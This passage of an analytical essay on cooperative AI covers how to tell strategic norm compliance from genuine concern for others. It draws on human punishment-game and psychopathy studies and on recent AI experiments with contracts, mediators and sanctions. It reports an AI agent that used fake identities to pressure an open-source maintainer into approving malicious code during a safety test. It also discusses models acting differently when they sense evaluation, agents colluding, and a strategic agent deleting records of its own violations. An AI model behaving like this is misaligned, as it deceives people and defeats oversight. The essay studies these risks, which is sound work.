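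Familiarity with game theory is harder to rule out. Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as situations such as a trade negotiation, but both models still wrote strategies that drew on game theory. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents whose contributions declined were much more likely than cooperative agents to justify their choices by citing Nash equilibrium. Such agents may be repeating the textbook answer for a selfish player. This matters for predicting what they will do elsewhere, but if a model defects in a real negotiation because it recognises a prisoner's dilemma, its partner still loses just as much.

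Changing one social fact and leaving everything else the same gives better evidence of strategy. GPT-5 passed this test in the El Farol game, because its choice changed with what the other players had announced. Several models in the gossip experiment also passed, by giving more when a good reputation was worth more. Most of the other results don't show whether a model was responding to the group or following a fixed habit.

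Outside games, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed the code was malicious and refused.

This tactic depends on knowing that a maintainer who hears the same request from several people has reason to think many users want it. The fake identities exploited a maintainer's willingness to listen to users. The agent did not pick this tactic from a list of moves, and the institute said the behaviour arose without specific prompting. However, Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports the institute's caution that the design of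 its tests had encouraged such behaviour.

The agent may have known that it was breaking a norm, but the incident alone doesn't show this. The agent showed little sign of spite, since it used deception to get the code approved.

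## How can strategic compliance be told from concern for others?

Suppose two warehouse robots return every tool while a supervisor is watching. The first does it because other robots need the tools, and the second only because the supervisor would otherwise lock it out of the tool store. The supervisor can't tell the robots apart by watching them for longer.

To see why, suppose the supervisor thinks a new robot is equally likely to be of either kind. When the robots know that someone is watching, both kinds comply 95% of the time. A return is then just as likely from one kind as from the other, so the probability that the robot cares stays at 50% after one return or a thousand. When they believe that nobody is watching, the caring kind complies 90% of the time and the strategic kind 20%. If a hidden camera records one return under those conditions, Bayes' rule raises the probability that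 the robot cares to

*(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%*

A second such return would raise it to 95%. A violation instead of the first return would have lowered it from 50% to 11%.

The calculation leaves out a third kind of robot, which returns tools only because that is the rule, whoever benefits. It would pass the hidden-camera test without caring about anyone. So there are two problems: telling strategic compliance from unconditional compliance, and telling unconditional compliance from concern for others.

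### What people do when nobody can punish them

Watching people without their suspecting it is hard, but researchers can remove the threat of punishment and see what changes. Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) did this while scanning people's brains, in *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*. According to Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*, 24 male students each divided money between themselves and another person. They split it almost equally when the other person could punish an unfair division, but gave away less than 10% on average when punishment was impossible.

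The students also filled in a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, a combination of selfishness and opportunism. Those with high scores gave less when there was no threat and were best at avoiding punishment when there was one, so they earned the most. In students with higher scores, the threat produced more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that seems to assess threats.

Makwana, Grön and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Mechanism of Strategic Social Choice under Sanction-Induced Norm Compliance*, used a game of the same kind. In each round, the participant divided 100 units, and both sides had another 25 in reserve. In the rounds with a threat, the recipient could spend its reserve on punishment, and each unit spent took five from the participant. Some participants played with people and others with a computer that imitated people's punishments. Overall, the two groups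 gave similar amounts. A computer has no use for money, so concern for the recipient probably explains little of the giving in either group. (The two studies share researchers and may share participants, so they are not necessarily independent evidence.)

Spitzer and colleagues measured strategic compliance as the difference between what a person gave with and without the threat. Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018), in *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, object that this measure gives opposite kinds of people the same score, since someone who always gives 50 units and someone who always gives nothing both score zero. Gianotti and colleagues had 184 people in Basel play four rounds with the threat and four without, and sorted them by how much they gave in each condition. The table shows the three resulting groups.

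| Group | Share of people | Units given without threat | Units given with threat | Average earnings (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliers | 13.6% | 29.8 | 45.4 | 18.82 |
| Sanction-based compliers | 57.1% | 2.4 | 43.2 | 22.20 |
| Non-compliers | 29.3% | 4.2 | 21.5 | 18.58 |

Under threat of punishment, the first two groups differed by only about two units. An observer who saw someone give nearly half could rule out most non-compliers, but the chance that the person was a voluntary complier would be only about 19% (25 of the 130 people in the first two groups). Even the voluntary compliers gave a third less when nobody could punish them, so the groups are less distinct than their names suggest.

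Machiavellianism did not differ significantly between the groups. Gianotti and colleagues compared groups instead of looking for a correlation, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, but their sample was almost eight times as large. A questionnaire on selfishness may therefore be a poor way to identify strategic compliers. Brain activity isn't much better for judging individuals. Voluntary compliers had more baseline activity in a region associated with understanding other people, but across all participants that activity correlated with giving without a threat at only about 0.18.

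The non-compliers gave too little under threat and earned less than the sanction-based compliers, which is puzzling if selfish people respond to incentives. Gianotti and colleagues found signs of weaker self-control in the non-compliers' brain activity. They suggest that this group struggled to give up money now to avoid a penalty later, which would mean that strategic compliance takes some self-control.

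Removing the possibility of punishment can also change the norm. Scientific American points out that a person who divides money and can't be punished has all the power, and that people may think a powerful person is entitled to keep more. Some of those who gave less when they couldn't be punished may have been following a different norm, not just their own interests.

A known last round also removes the incentive. But a person might stop cooperating in that round because they expect the other player to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these reasons with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that compares how the same person behaves with and without future rounds, while controlling for what they expect of the other player. Some players returned cooperation except in the final round, as someone building a reputation would.

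Even returning cooperation only when there are future rounds doesn't prove that someone is calculating. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, the same researchers designed games in which this strategy could not maximise a player's payoff, whatever that player believed about the other. It was still one of the most common cooperative strategies. People may learn "cooperate until the end" as a rule of thumb and apply it where it doesn't pay.

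### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and guilt. If people with psychopathy judge right and wrong as others do, that is evidence that a person can know moral norms well without caring about the people those norms protect.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared the answers to 21 moral dilemmas given by 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and by 35 men from the general population. The dilemmas included whether they would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or push a man off a footbridge to stop it. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than by physical contact. Their answers did not differ significantly (P = 0.81), even though the psychopaths,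 unlike the others, had shown no significant rise in stress hormone during a stressful task.

Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas about physically harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths were more willing to do it by 20 to 40 percentage points. The question was also "Would you do it?", which measures what a person would choose, not what they judge to be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports a difference between the two and notes that earlier results conflict.

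The psychopaths may have lied. To check for this, Cima and colleagues asked them directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal, and again found no significant difference. But someone who wanted to make a good impression would give the approved answer to those questions too. Such faking is less of a problem than it seems for the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong, because a person has to know the approved answer to fake it. The claim that they don't care rests mostly on the men's diagnoses and crimes, because the dilemmas didn't measure caring.

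In earlier experiments, adult psychopaths typically judged breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, to be as forbidden as moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter. This suggested that they lack moral knowledge. But an offender who wants to look reformed may condemn everything. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* describes a forced-choice version of the task, which leaves less room for this strategy. Among 109 offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they told moral wrongs from breaches of convention, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

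Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for moral dilemmas and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers asked some American participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The title of Cima and colleagues' paper, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, is therefore roughly right about knowledge but somewhat too simple.

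*Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* contrasts Machiavellians, who are very sensitive to the threat of punishment, with psychopathic people, who disregard it. Psychopaths are therefore not typical strategic compliers. An agent can know a norm and care about nobody, yet still fail to obey when obeying would serve its own interests.

### How a minority can hide everyone else's motives

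Motives are even harder to infer from how a whole group behaves. Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a group's behaviour depends on which members give the others a reason to imitate them. A few selfish people can lead a mostly caring group to act selfishly, and a few caring people can lead a mostly selfish group to cooperate.

As an example of the first case, suppose four people contribute to a shared project. Three will cooperate if others do, so each gives the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. The fourth is selfish and gives nothing. If the three begin with 12 tokens each, they give 8 in the second round, 5.3 in the third and 1.6 in the sixth. A newcomer who saw only the sixth round might conclude that all four were selfish.

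The punishment game above illustrates the second case. A self-interested recipient would never punish, because punishing costs money and the two players won't meet again. The threat therefore comes entirely from recipients who care about something else, such as fairness or revenge. Suppose a share *q* of recipients would spend their whole reserve to punish someone who gives nothing, which would wipe out all 125 of that person's units, and that the rest would never punish. A selfish person who gives nothing gets 125(1 − *q*) on average, while one who gives half gets a safe 75. Giving half is better when

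*125(1 − q) < 75, or q > 0.4*

If 41% of recipients are punishers, every selfish person who knows this will share equally. An observer would see a fair group, although most of its members might care only about themselves. If self-interested people replaced a few of the punishers, the equal sharing could stop. A designer who replaces some agents in a cooperative group runs the same risk.

### Which tests would work for AI agents?

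In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes testing AI agents for specific properties instead of drawing conclusions from more prisoner's dilemma experiments. The list of 27 properties, compiled with help from experts at a 2025 workshop, separates normative competence from normative compliance, the tendency to follow norms. Tilli suggests dividing compliance further into instrumental compliance, where the agent follows norms to avoid the consequences of violating them, and compliance that doesn't depend on such calculations. Altruism and spite are listed separately from compliance, with spite under "positional preferences".

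A good score on one property says little about the others. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, judges that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but notes that an agent can know the right action and be disinclined to take it. (Lazar uses "normative competence" for both abilities, so the term is broader there than in Tilli's list.)

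The human experiments suggest several ways to find out why an agent complies. The table applies them to a warehouse robot that has always returned its tools, assuming the robot understands its situation and believes what the supervisor tells it.

| Change | Strategic complier | Follows the rule unconditionally | Cares about the other robots' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the last job before the robot leaves for good | Drops the tool | Returns it | Returns it |
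| Nobody can find out who dropped the tool | Drops it | Returns it | Returns it |
| The supervisor no longer punishes anyone | Drops it, unless it values its reputation | Returns it | Returns it |
| Nobody will ever need the tool again, but the supervisor still punishes | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it only if the penalty is worth avoiding |
| A neighbour needs the tool on the floor, and nobody can see | Does whatever is easiest | Returns it | Leaves it for the neighbour |

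The first three changes identify the strategic complier but don't distinguish between the other two. To do that, the designer needs a case where the rule conflicts with the others' welfare, like the last one. Combining the tests also helps, because any single act might be a mistake.

Cooperation in a test isn't always good evidence of concern for others. Tilli warns that a model may cooperate because it isn't good enough at pursuing its goals to see how it could gain by defecting. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, GPT-4o mini kept giving in games with a known end, and it is hard to tell whether this was goodwill or a failure to think ahead. A tester could ask the same model, in a separate task, which action would earn more. If it knows the answer, its generosity is better evidence of goodwill. Tilli wrote that current models were not very strategic, but some of the reasoning models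 in the gossip experiment did stop giving when the game had a known end, so this explanation no longer applies to all models.

Failing a test can also mislead. An agent that cooperates only if others do may stop in the last round because it expects its partner to stop. Tests can control for this expectation, as Reuben and Suetens did, for instance by letting the agent choose after it has seen its partner cooperate.

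Models' choices can also depend heavily on how a researcher describes a game, as Tilli notes, so a tester would have to repeat each comparison in many settings.

### What if the agent knows it is a test?

All these tests work only if the agent believes that its action is private or that the sanction is gone. Tilli cites several works from 2024 and 2025 which indicate that language models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, and thinks this is especially likely when the scenario is very different from their usual work. For example, a prompt that describes a fishing village and includes a payoff table gives a model good evidence that a researcher will read its answers.

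In the warehouse example, suppose each kind of robot suspects a hidden camera 80% of the time and then behaves as it does when someone is watching. The strategic robot returns the tool with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the caring one with probability 0.94. A return therefore raises the probability that the robot cares from 50% to only 54%, compared with 82% if neither kind suspects a camera.

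A violation is still fairly informative, because it lowers the probability to 23%. Suspicion therefore weakens the evidence from passing a test more than the evidence from failing one. But it also makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent that cares about others may see no harm in defecting against characters it knows are fictional, just as a kind person may bluff at poker.

Testers can try to make the test look like ordinary work. Tilli thinks this is easier, at least in some cases, when a task tests one property than when it simulates a whole social dilemma. Testers can also record a few of the agents' actions during real work, in places where the agents have reason to think that nobody is looking. If agents learn of this practice, they will start to suspect that they are being recorded everywhere. The test then loses its value as a measurement, but the suspicion gives strategic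 agents a reason to comply.

A test result also applies only to the agent that took the test, and the same would be true of any certificate of good character. Tilli points out that current models' tendencies come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, and are probably weak evidence of how future agents with other purposes would behave.

### When does the motive matter?

A strategically compliant agent does no more harm than a caring one while it has an incentive to comply. Suppose each robot takes 1,000 actions and believes nobody is watching for only ten of them. With the compliance rates above, the strategic robot commits about 58 violations and the caring one about 51. Most of these are slips that both make under supervision. A designer could reasonably ignore the difference. But if half the actions are unwatched, the strategic robot commits 425 violations and the caring one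 75.

The size of the temptation also matters. A strategic robot that faces a 20% chance of a 10-minute lockout for not returning a tool might return its tools for years because each trip takes 1 minute, then drop one when the trip would take an hour. Its record would not have predicted this, because it had never faced such a large temptation. Even certain detection would not have stopped it, since the penalty is only 10 minutes.

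Motives matter most when an agent can influence the sanctions or is responsible for enforcing them. A strategic robot that gains access to its supervisor's records may find it easier to delete the evidence of its violations than to avoid committing them. Strategic enforcers will punish violations only as long as they benefit from doing so.

An agent's predictability sometimes matters more to a designer than its concern for others. At a busy junction, a robot that sometimes gives up its right of way out of kindness could cause more collisions than a selfish one that always follows the rule. But if the designer wants to promote a robot to supervisor, its good behaviour under the old supervisor is weak evidence of how it will behave without one.

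## Are rules enough, or must agents also care about others?

The warehouse's designer may never learn why a robot returns its tools. The designer can set rules under which even a selfish robot does best to return them, so that its motive doesn't matter. Game theorists call such rules a mechanism. The designer can also build robots that care about each other's work, so that they do the right thing even where no rule makes them.

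### Four mechanisms for selfish agents

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms in *CoopEval*, using the same language models for each: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma.

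In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. If one player names $5, the other earns $6 by naming $4 but only $5 by naming $5. But if both name $4, either could earn $5 by switching to $3, and so on down to $2.

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each mechanism can change this. In this version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

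The simplest mechanism is repetition. After each round, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again, and they could see the last three rounds. A defector gains 1 immediately, but if its partner then stops cooperating, it loses 1 in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average.

Under the reputation mechanism, agents changed partners every round but could see what their new partner had recently done. In a fuller version, they could also see what the partner's earlier partners had done, which helps distinguish cheating from punishing a cheater.

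A mediator is a trusted third party that plays for any agent that asks, following a plan that everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates if both agents delegate to it and defects if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on its own. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same as it would by defecting itself. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting on its own.

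A contract is an agreement to make payments that depend on what the players do. Suppose a lone defector has to pay its partner 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting then yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting yields 1. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on them. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

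| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is the best evidence here in favour of rules. Selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but when there was one, it removed models that used it badly, such as GPT-4o, which sometimes randomised its choice to stay unpredictable. The models most often justified their choices by their own payoffs and almost never by social norms, so their cooperation didn't depend on goodwill.

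Reputation worked surprisingly badly, given that gossip had worked well for several models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, each group ran on a single model and agents read messages of praise or blame, whereas these groups were mixed and agents read bare records. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record at all, which makes little sense for either a selfish or a kind agent. Reputation also worked slightly better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models may have handled long records poorly.

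None of the four mechanisms guarantees cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can support cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium. For example, an agent gains nothing by accepting a contract that everyone else will reject.

Spite can instead keep an agent from signing at all. The payment of 2 fully compensates the victim of a defection, so even a very spiteful agent gains nothing by defecting once it has signed. But signing raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 2, which is worth 1 − α to an agent with spite weight α. An agent with α above 1 will therefore refuse to sign. It will refuse to delegate to the mediator for the same reason, so restraining it requires rules that don't need its consent.

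### Sanctions without consent

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose rules of this kind. They argue that designers can't rely on an AI agent's values, because a capable agent may behave well during testing but drop its principles under pressure. An instruction in a prompt is like a norm with no penalty for breaking it, and they want to impose penalties from outside the agent.

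The proposal centres on a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The chart also specifies what evidence is needed to change an agent's standing and how the agent can return to good standing. One program checks public records for violations, and another applies the listed penalties. To deter selfish agents, the expected sanction must exceed the most that any of them could gain by breaking a rule.

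Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea on a case where cooperation between the agents is the problem. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. Such firms can collude by each specialising in a different product, which reduces competition and keeps prices high. The researchers ran 90 simulated markets under each of three conditions and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

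With no rules, the average collusion score was 3.1, and half the markets reached the severe level. Under the governance graph, the average was 1.8, and 5.6% of markets reached that level. Banning collusion in the agents' prompts, with no penalty, made no reliable difference.

A score of 2 still counts as moderate collusion, so the sanctions reduced collusion without ending it. Agents under the governance graph received a notice every round about their standing and the penalties, so some of the effect may have come from these reminders. The scores measure only how far the firms divided the market, which is also what the system punished. If two firms had cut production of both products evenly, the scores would not have reflected this collusion.

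Pierucci and colleagues also argue that it is easier to check rules than agents. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, but designers need to check a set of rules only once. This seems too optimistic, because to set the sanctions, a designer has to know the most an agent could gain by breaking a rule, and that gain can grow with the number of agents it could exploit or collude with.

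### What a rule can't see

A sanction can respond only to what a monitor can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it can't require them to try hard if nobody can measure their effort.

Huang and colleagues therefore recommend prosocial agents, which try to maximise

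*own payoff + λ × total welfare*

where total welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, including the agent's own. With two agents, λ = 1 gives the other's payoff half the weight of the agent's own, so it is equivalent to α = −½. As λ grows, the two weights become nearly equal. In the first prisoner's dilemma described above, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, cooperating costs an agent 1 and raises the total by 2. An agent therefore cooperates if λ is above ½.

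The argument for needing agents that care about others starts with a limit on rules. A rule that can't distinguish two situations has to treat them alike, even if the best action differs between them. Huang and colleagues call a group of such situations "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all of them.

They then assume that under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a situation where none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. Their theorem states that, in this case, every available mechanism leaves selfish agents with less total welfare on average than they could have had. This holds even if the agents always settle on the best equilibrium open to them. The average loss is at least

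*p × γ*

where *p* is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best.

Suppose a warehouse robot has finished with a drill. In 80% of cases it is in a far corner, where returning the drill takes it 2 minutes and saves the other robots 6 minutes of searching. In the other 20%, it is at a busy bench near the shelf, and a neighbour there needs the drill next. Returning it then takes the robot 1 minute but makes the neighbour spend 3 minutes waiting and fetching it. The best robot would return the drill from the corner and leave it at the bench.

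The supervisor can see whether the drill is on its shelf, but not which case applies. It can only fine the robot a fixed number of minutes for not returning the drill and give those minutes to the other robots. The table shows the total time lost by all the robots, not counting the fine, which only moves time between them.

| Arrangement | Far corner (80%) | Busy bench (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
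| Selfish robot, fine below 1 minute | Leaves it: 6 | Leaves it: 0 | 4.8 |
| Selfish robot, fine between 1 and 2 minutes | Leaves it: 6 | Returns it: 4 | 5.6 |
| Selfish robot, fine above 2 minutes | Returns it: 2 | Returns it: 4 | 2.4 |
| Best possible | Returns it: 2 | Leaves it: 0 | 1.6 |

No fine gets both cases right, because it would have to be at least 2 minutes for the corner and at most 1 minute for the bench. The best fine loses 0.8 minutes per job compared with the ideal, and this equals the theorem's minimum loss of 0.2 × 4.

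A prosocial robot with λ above ½ makes the right choice in both cases without a fine. If there is a fine of 3 minutes and λ = 1, the robot still leaves the drill for its neighbour and accepts the fine, because returning the drill would waste 4 minutes in total. The same fine makes selfish robots return their tools, so a designer with a mixed group could set a moderate fine that restrains the selfish robots but still lets the prosocial ones break the rule when that helps.

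### How much does the theorem prove?

The theorem adds little to its main assumption, which is that the best outcomes aren't equilibria for selfish agents. The proof takes only a few lines to show that such agents can't settle on those outcomes. The theorem's importance depends on how often the assumption holds.

Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which rules alone leave a loss in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. One is that an agent can defect without leaving evidence, as when nobody can measure effort. The other is that the agent gains more by defecting than the largest available penalty or reward can offset, as when a robot would need an hour to return a tool but faces only a 10-minute lockout. Both conditions are common enough to matter, though they acknowledge that there need be no loss if rules can cover every relevant detail or if payments are unlimited. They seem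 to have become more cautious since May 2026, when they wrote that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML limits this to "common" mechanisms.

A designer can sometimes get the missing information by asking for it. In the warehouse, the supervisor could waive the fine whenever a neighbour confirms that it wants the drill left out. The neighbour gains 3 minutes by confirming this when it is true and nothing when it is false, so even selfish robots would leave the drill out when the neighbour wants it and put it away otherwise. This fails if the first robot can reward its neighbour for lying, because the two could then share the 2 minutes saved while others in the warehouse search for the drill.

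Huang and colleagues discuss a more general version of this objection, made by economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. If people can predict their possible payoffs, they may be able to write a contract about those payoffs without describing the situations that produce them. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate later, which other economists have disputed. The disagreement is about how well people can plan ahead, so the theorem can't settle it.

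Huang and colleagues prove that prosocial agents can reach the best outcome, but only if the agents can tell which situation they are in. A robot with λ = 1 that couldn't tell the corner from the bench would always return the drill and lose 2.4 minutes on average, which is no better than a selfish robot does under the best fine. Prosocial agents are therefore most useful when they know something that the people who write the rules don't.

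### Hidden effort and a shared lake

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on five models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set of games, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, choosing both an action and how much effort to make. Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated an unenforced contract, and some negotiated one that a program enforced. Contracts could cover actions but not effort. The prompts told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total. The table shows how often pairs reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

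| | Told to be selfish | Given no such goal | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| **Unenforced contract** | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| **Enforced contract** | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

In the version without hidden effort, selfish agents with an enforced contract came within 16 percentage points of prosocial ones, a gap that could be due to chance. With hidden effort, the gap was about 60 points. Enforced contracts got the selfish agents to choose the cooperative action 82% of the time, but many of them made little effort. This supports the idea that selfish agents will cheat on whatever a contract doesn't cover.

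The near-perfect scores in the last column mostly reflect an ability to follow instructions, because both agents had instructions to maximise the group's total and could see the payoffs. The same may be true of the agents without an assigned goal. Their score rose from 9% to 89% with a contract that nobody enforced, but an example prompt that Huang and colleagues reproduce includes an instruction to honour the agent's commitment.

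The table also counts near misses as complete failures. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, Huang and colleagues' method of adding effort gives two cooperators 2⅔ each if both work hard. If only one works hard, that agent gets 2⅙ and the other gets 3. If neither does, they get 2 each.

A selfish agent bound to cooperate would therefore slack if its partner worked hard, but work hard if its partner slacked. In the best equilibrium, one works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 5⅙ out of a possible 5⅓. The loss required by the theorem is only about 3% in this example. The actual agents did much worse in the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts. Most of their loss probably came from playing the game badly or still defecting, and a better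 mechanism might have recovered some of it.

In the other experiment, five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons. The remaining fish doubled each month up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. In a less predictable version, the stock grew by a factor of either 1.5 or 2.5. Going from no prosocial agents to five raised the group's total catch by about 120 tons, compared with a maximum possible catch of 600 tons over 12 months of steady growth. It also made the fish last about four months longer.

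Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced it by 28 tons when growth was steady, mainly because the agents wrote rules that were far too strict. One group limited each agent to 1.5 tons per month until the lake recovered. When a contract was demonstrably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

In the steady lake, a rule of 10 tons each would have been ideal, and the agents could easily have written it. So this failure didn't happen because a contract couldn't cover the situation, and it is as much a reason to write better contracts as to make agents kinder.

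Huang and colleagues also estimated how prosocial the models were without special instructions or contracts. GPT-4o's choices fitted a λ of about 4, and the other four models' estimates were zero or close to it. A negative λ would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's choices best, which suggests a little spite. GPT-4o's λ is very uncertain because its choices were much noisier than the others' and the method does not easily separate generosity from randomness.

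### Who protects the agents that care?

An agent with λ above ½ cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma even if it knows that its partner will defect, because the partner gains more than the agent loses. A selfish agent therefore earns 1 more per encounter than prosocial agents do, however many of them there are. If agents that earned more became more common, as in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, the prosocial agents would gradually disappear. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can ruin a shared resource and end up with more than the others.

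They suggest that AI agents could inspect each other's code before they start to work together. The check wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose a gatekeeper lets two agents deal with each other only if both appear to be prosocial, and agents that it keeps apart get 1 each. It always recognises prosocial agents but mistakes a selfish one for prosocial with probability *e*. If a share *x* of agents are prosocial, they earn more than the selfish ones when

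*e < 2x/(1 + 2x)*

If half the agents are prosocial, the gatekeeper can let through up to half the impostors. If only 10% are prosocial, it can let through about 17%.

The gatekeeper has to make the decision, because an agent that only maximised Huang and colleagues' formula would agree to be exploited. It is also unclear what the gatekeeper should look for. Huang and colleagues made agents prosocial by adding a line to their prompts, which is easy to check. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets, a written ban on collusion had little effect on the agents' behaviour. This may be because Huang and colleagues' prompt replaced the agent's goal, while the ban left the goal of maximising profit in place and forbade one way of pursuing it. A gatekeeper who finds a prosocial instruction in a prompt can't be sure that nothing else in the agent's instructions or training conflicts with it,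 and tests of motive have their own problems.

Contracts offer another kind of protection. If a defector has to compensate its victim in full, a prosocial agent loses nothing by trusting the wrong partner. Although prosocial agents have the least need for rules to make them cooperate, this protection matters most to them, because a selfish agent would protect itself by defecting.

### Caring agents can still disagree

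Suppose A and B can share a machine on one of two schedules. The first gives A a benefit of 8 and B a benefit of 2, and the second gives them 4 each. If they can't agree, both get nothing. An agent that wants the largest total will insist on the first schedule, and one that wants equality will insist on the second. Two agents that care about each other could therefore end up with nothing.

Huang and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by always favouring the largest total, but designers would first have to agree to use it. Many people would also find a split of 8 to 2 unfair. Huang and colleagues recognise that maximising the total can produce unfair results, and they chose games in which the largest total came from an equal split.

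In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues found that common methods for training agents to cooperate tend to fail in bargaining problems where several outcomes are efficient and the agents disagree about which one is fair. They then designed agents that could adapt to a partner's idea of fairness, and these cooperated significantly more.

However, adaptable agents are easier to exploit. If B knows that A will insist on the first schedule, B is better off accepting 2 than getting nothing. But once others know that B gives way, any selfish partner has a reason to claim to hold whichever norm benefits it, much as some people switch between rules of fairness. If B never adapts, it will sometimes lose a deal with a partner that sincerely disagrees. Stastny and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is fundamental, so adapting can't prevent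 every failure to agree.

B could reduce the risk by accepting a norm only from partners that have followed it even when it left them worse off. B would need a record of how those partners behaved in other deals, so a reputation system would help even agents that already care about each other. A designer could also avoid the argument by choosing the schedule in advance, since agents with different ideas of fairness may accept a rule that neither would have picked.

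### Is it dangerous to teach agents social skills?

Agents need social skills to learn each other's norms, make credible promises and negotiate contracts. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that the same skills can do harm. An agent that understands what others believe can deceive them more easily. An agent that can make binding commitments can commit to threats as well as promises. Agents that cooperate well with each other can collude against everyone else.

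Dafoe and colleagues hope that the harmful uses will partly cancel out. If two negotiators both get better at making and resisting threats, neither may gain much over the other, but if both get better at finding good deals, both gain. This is plausible when the skills spread evenly, but less so when a person has to negotiate with an AI agent or an older agent meets a newer one.

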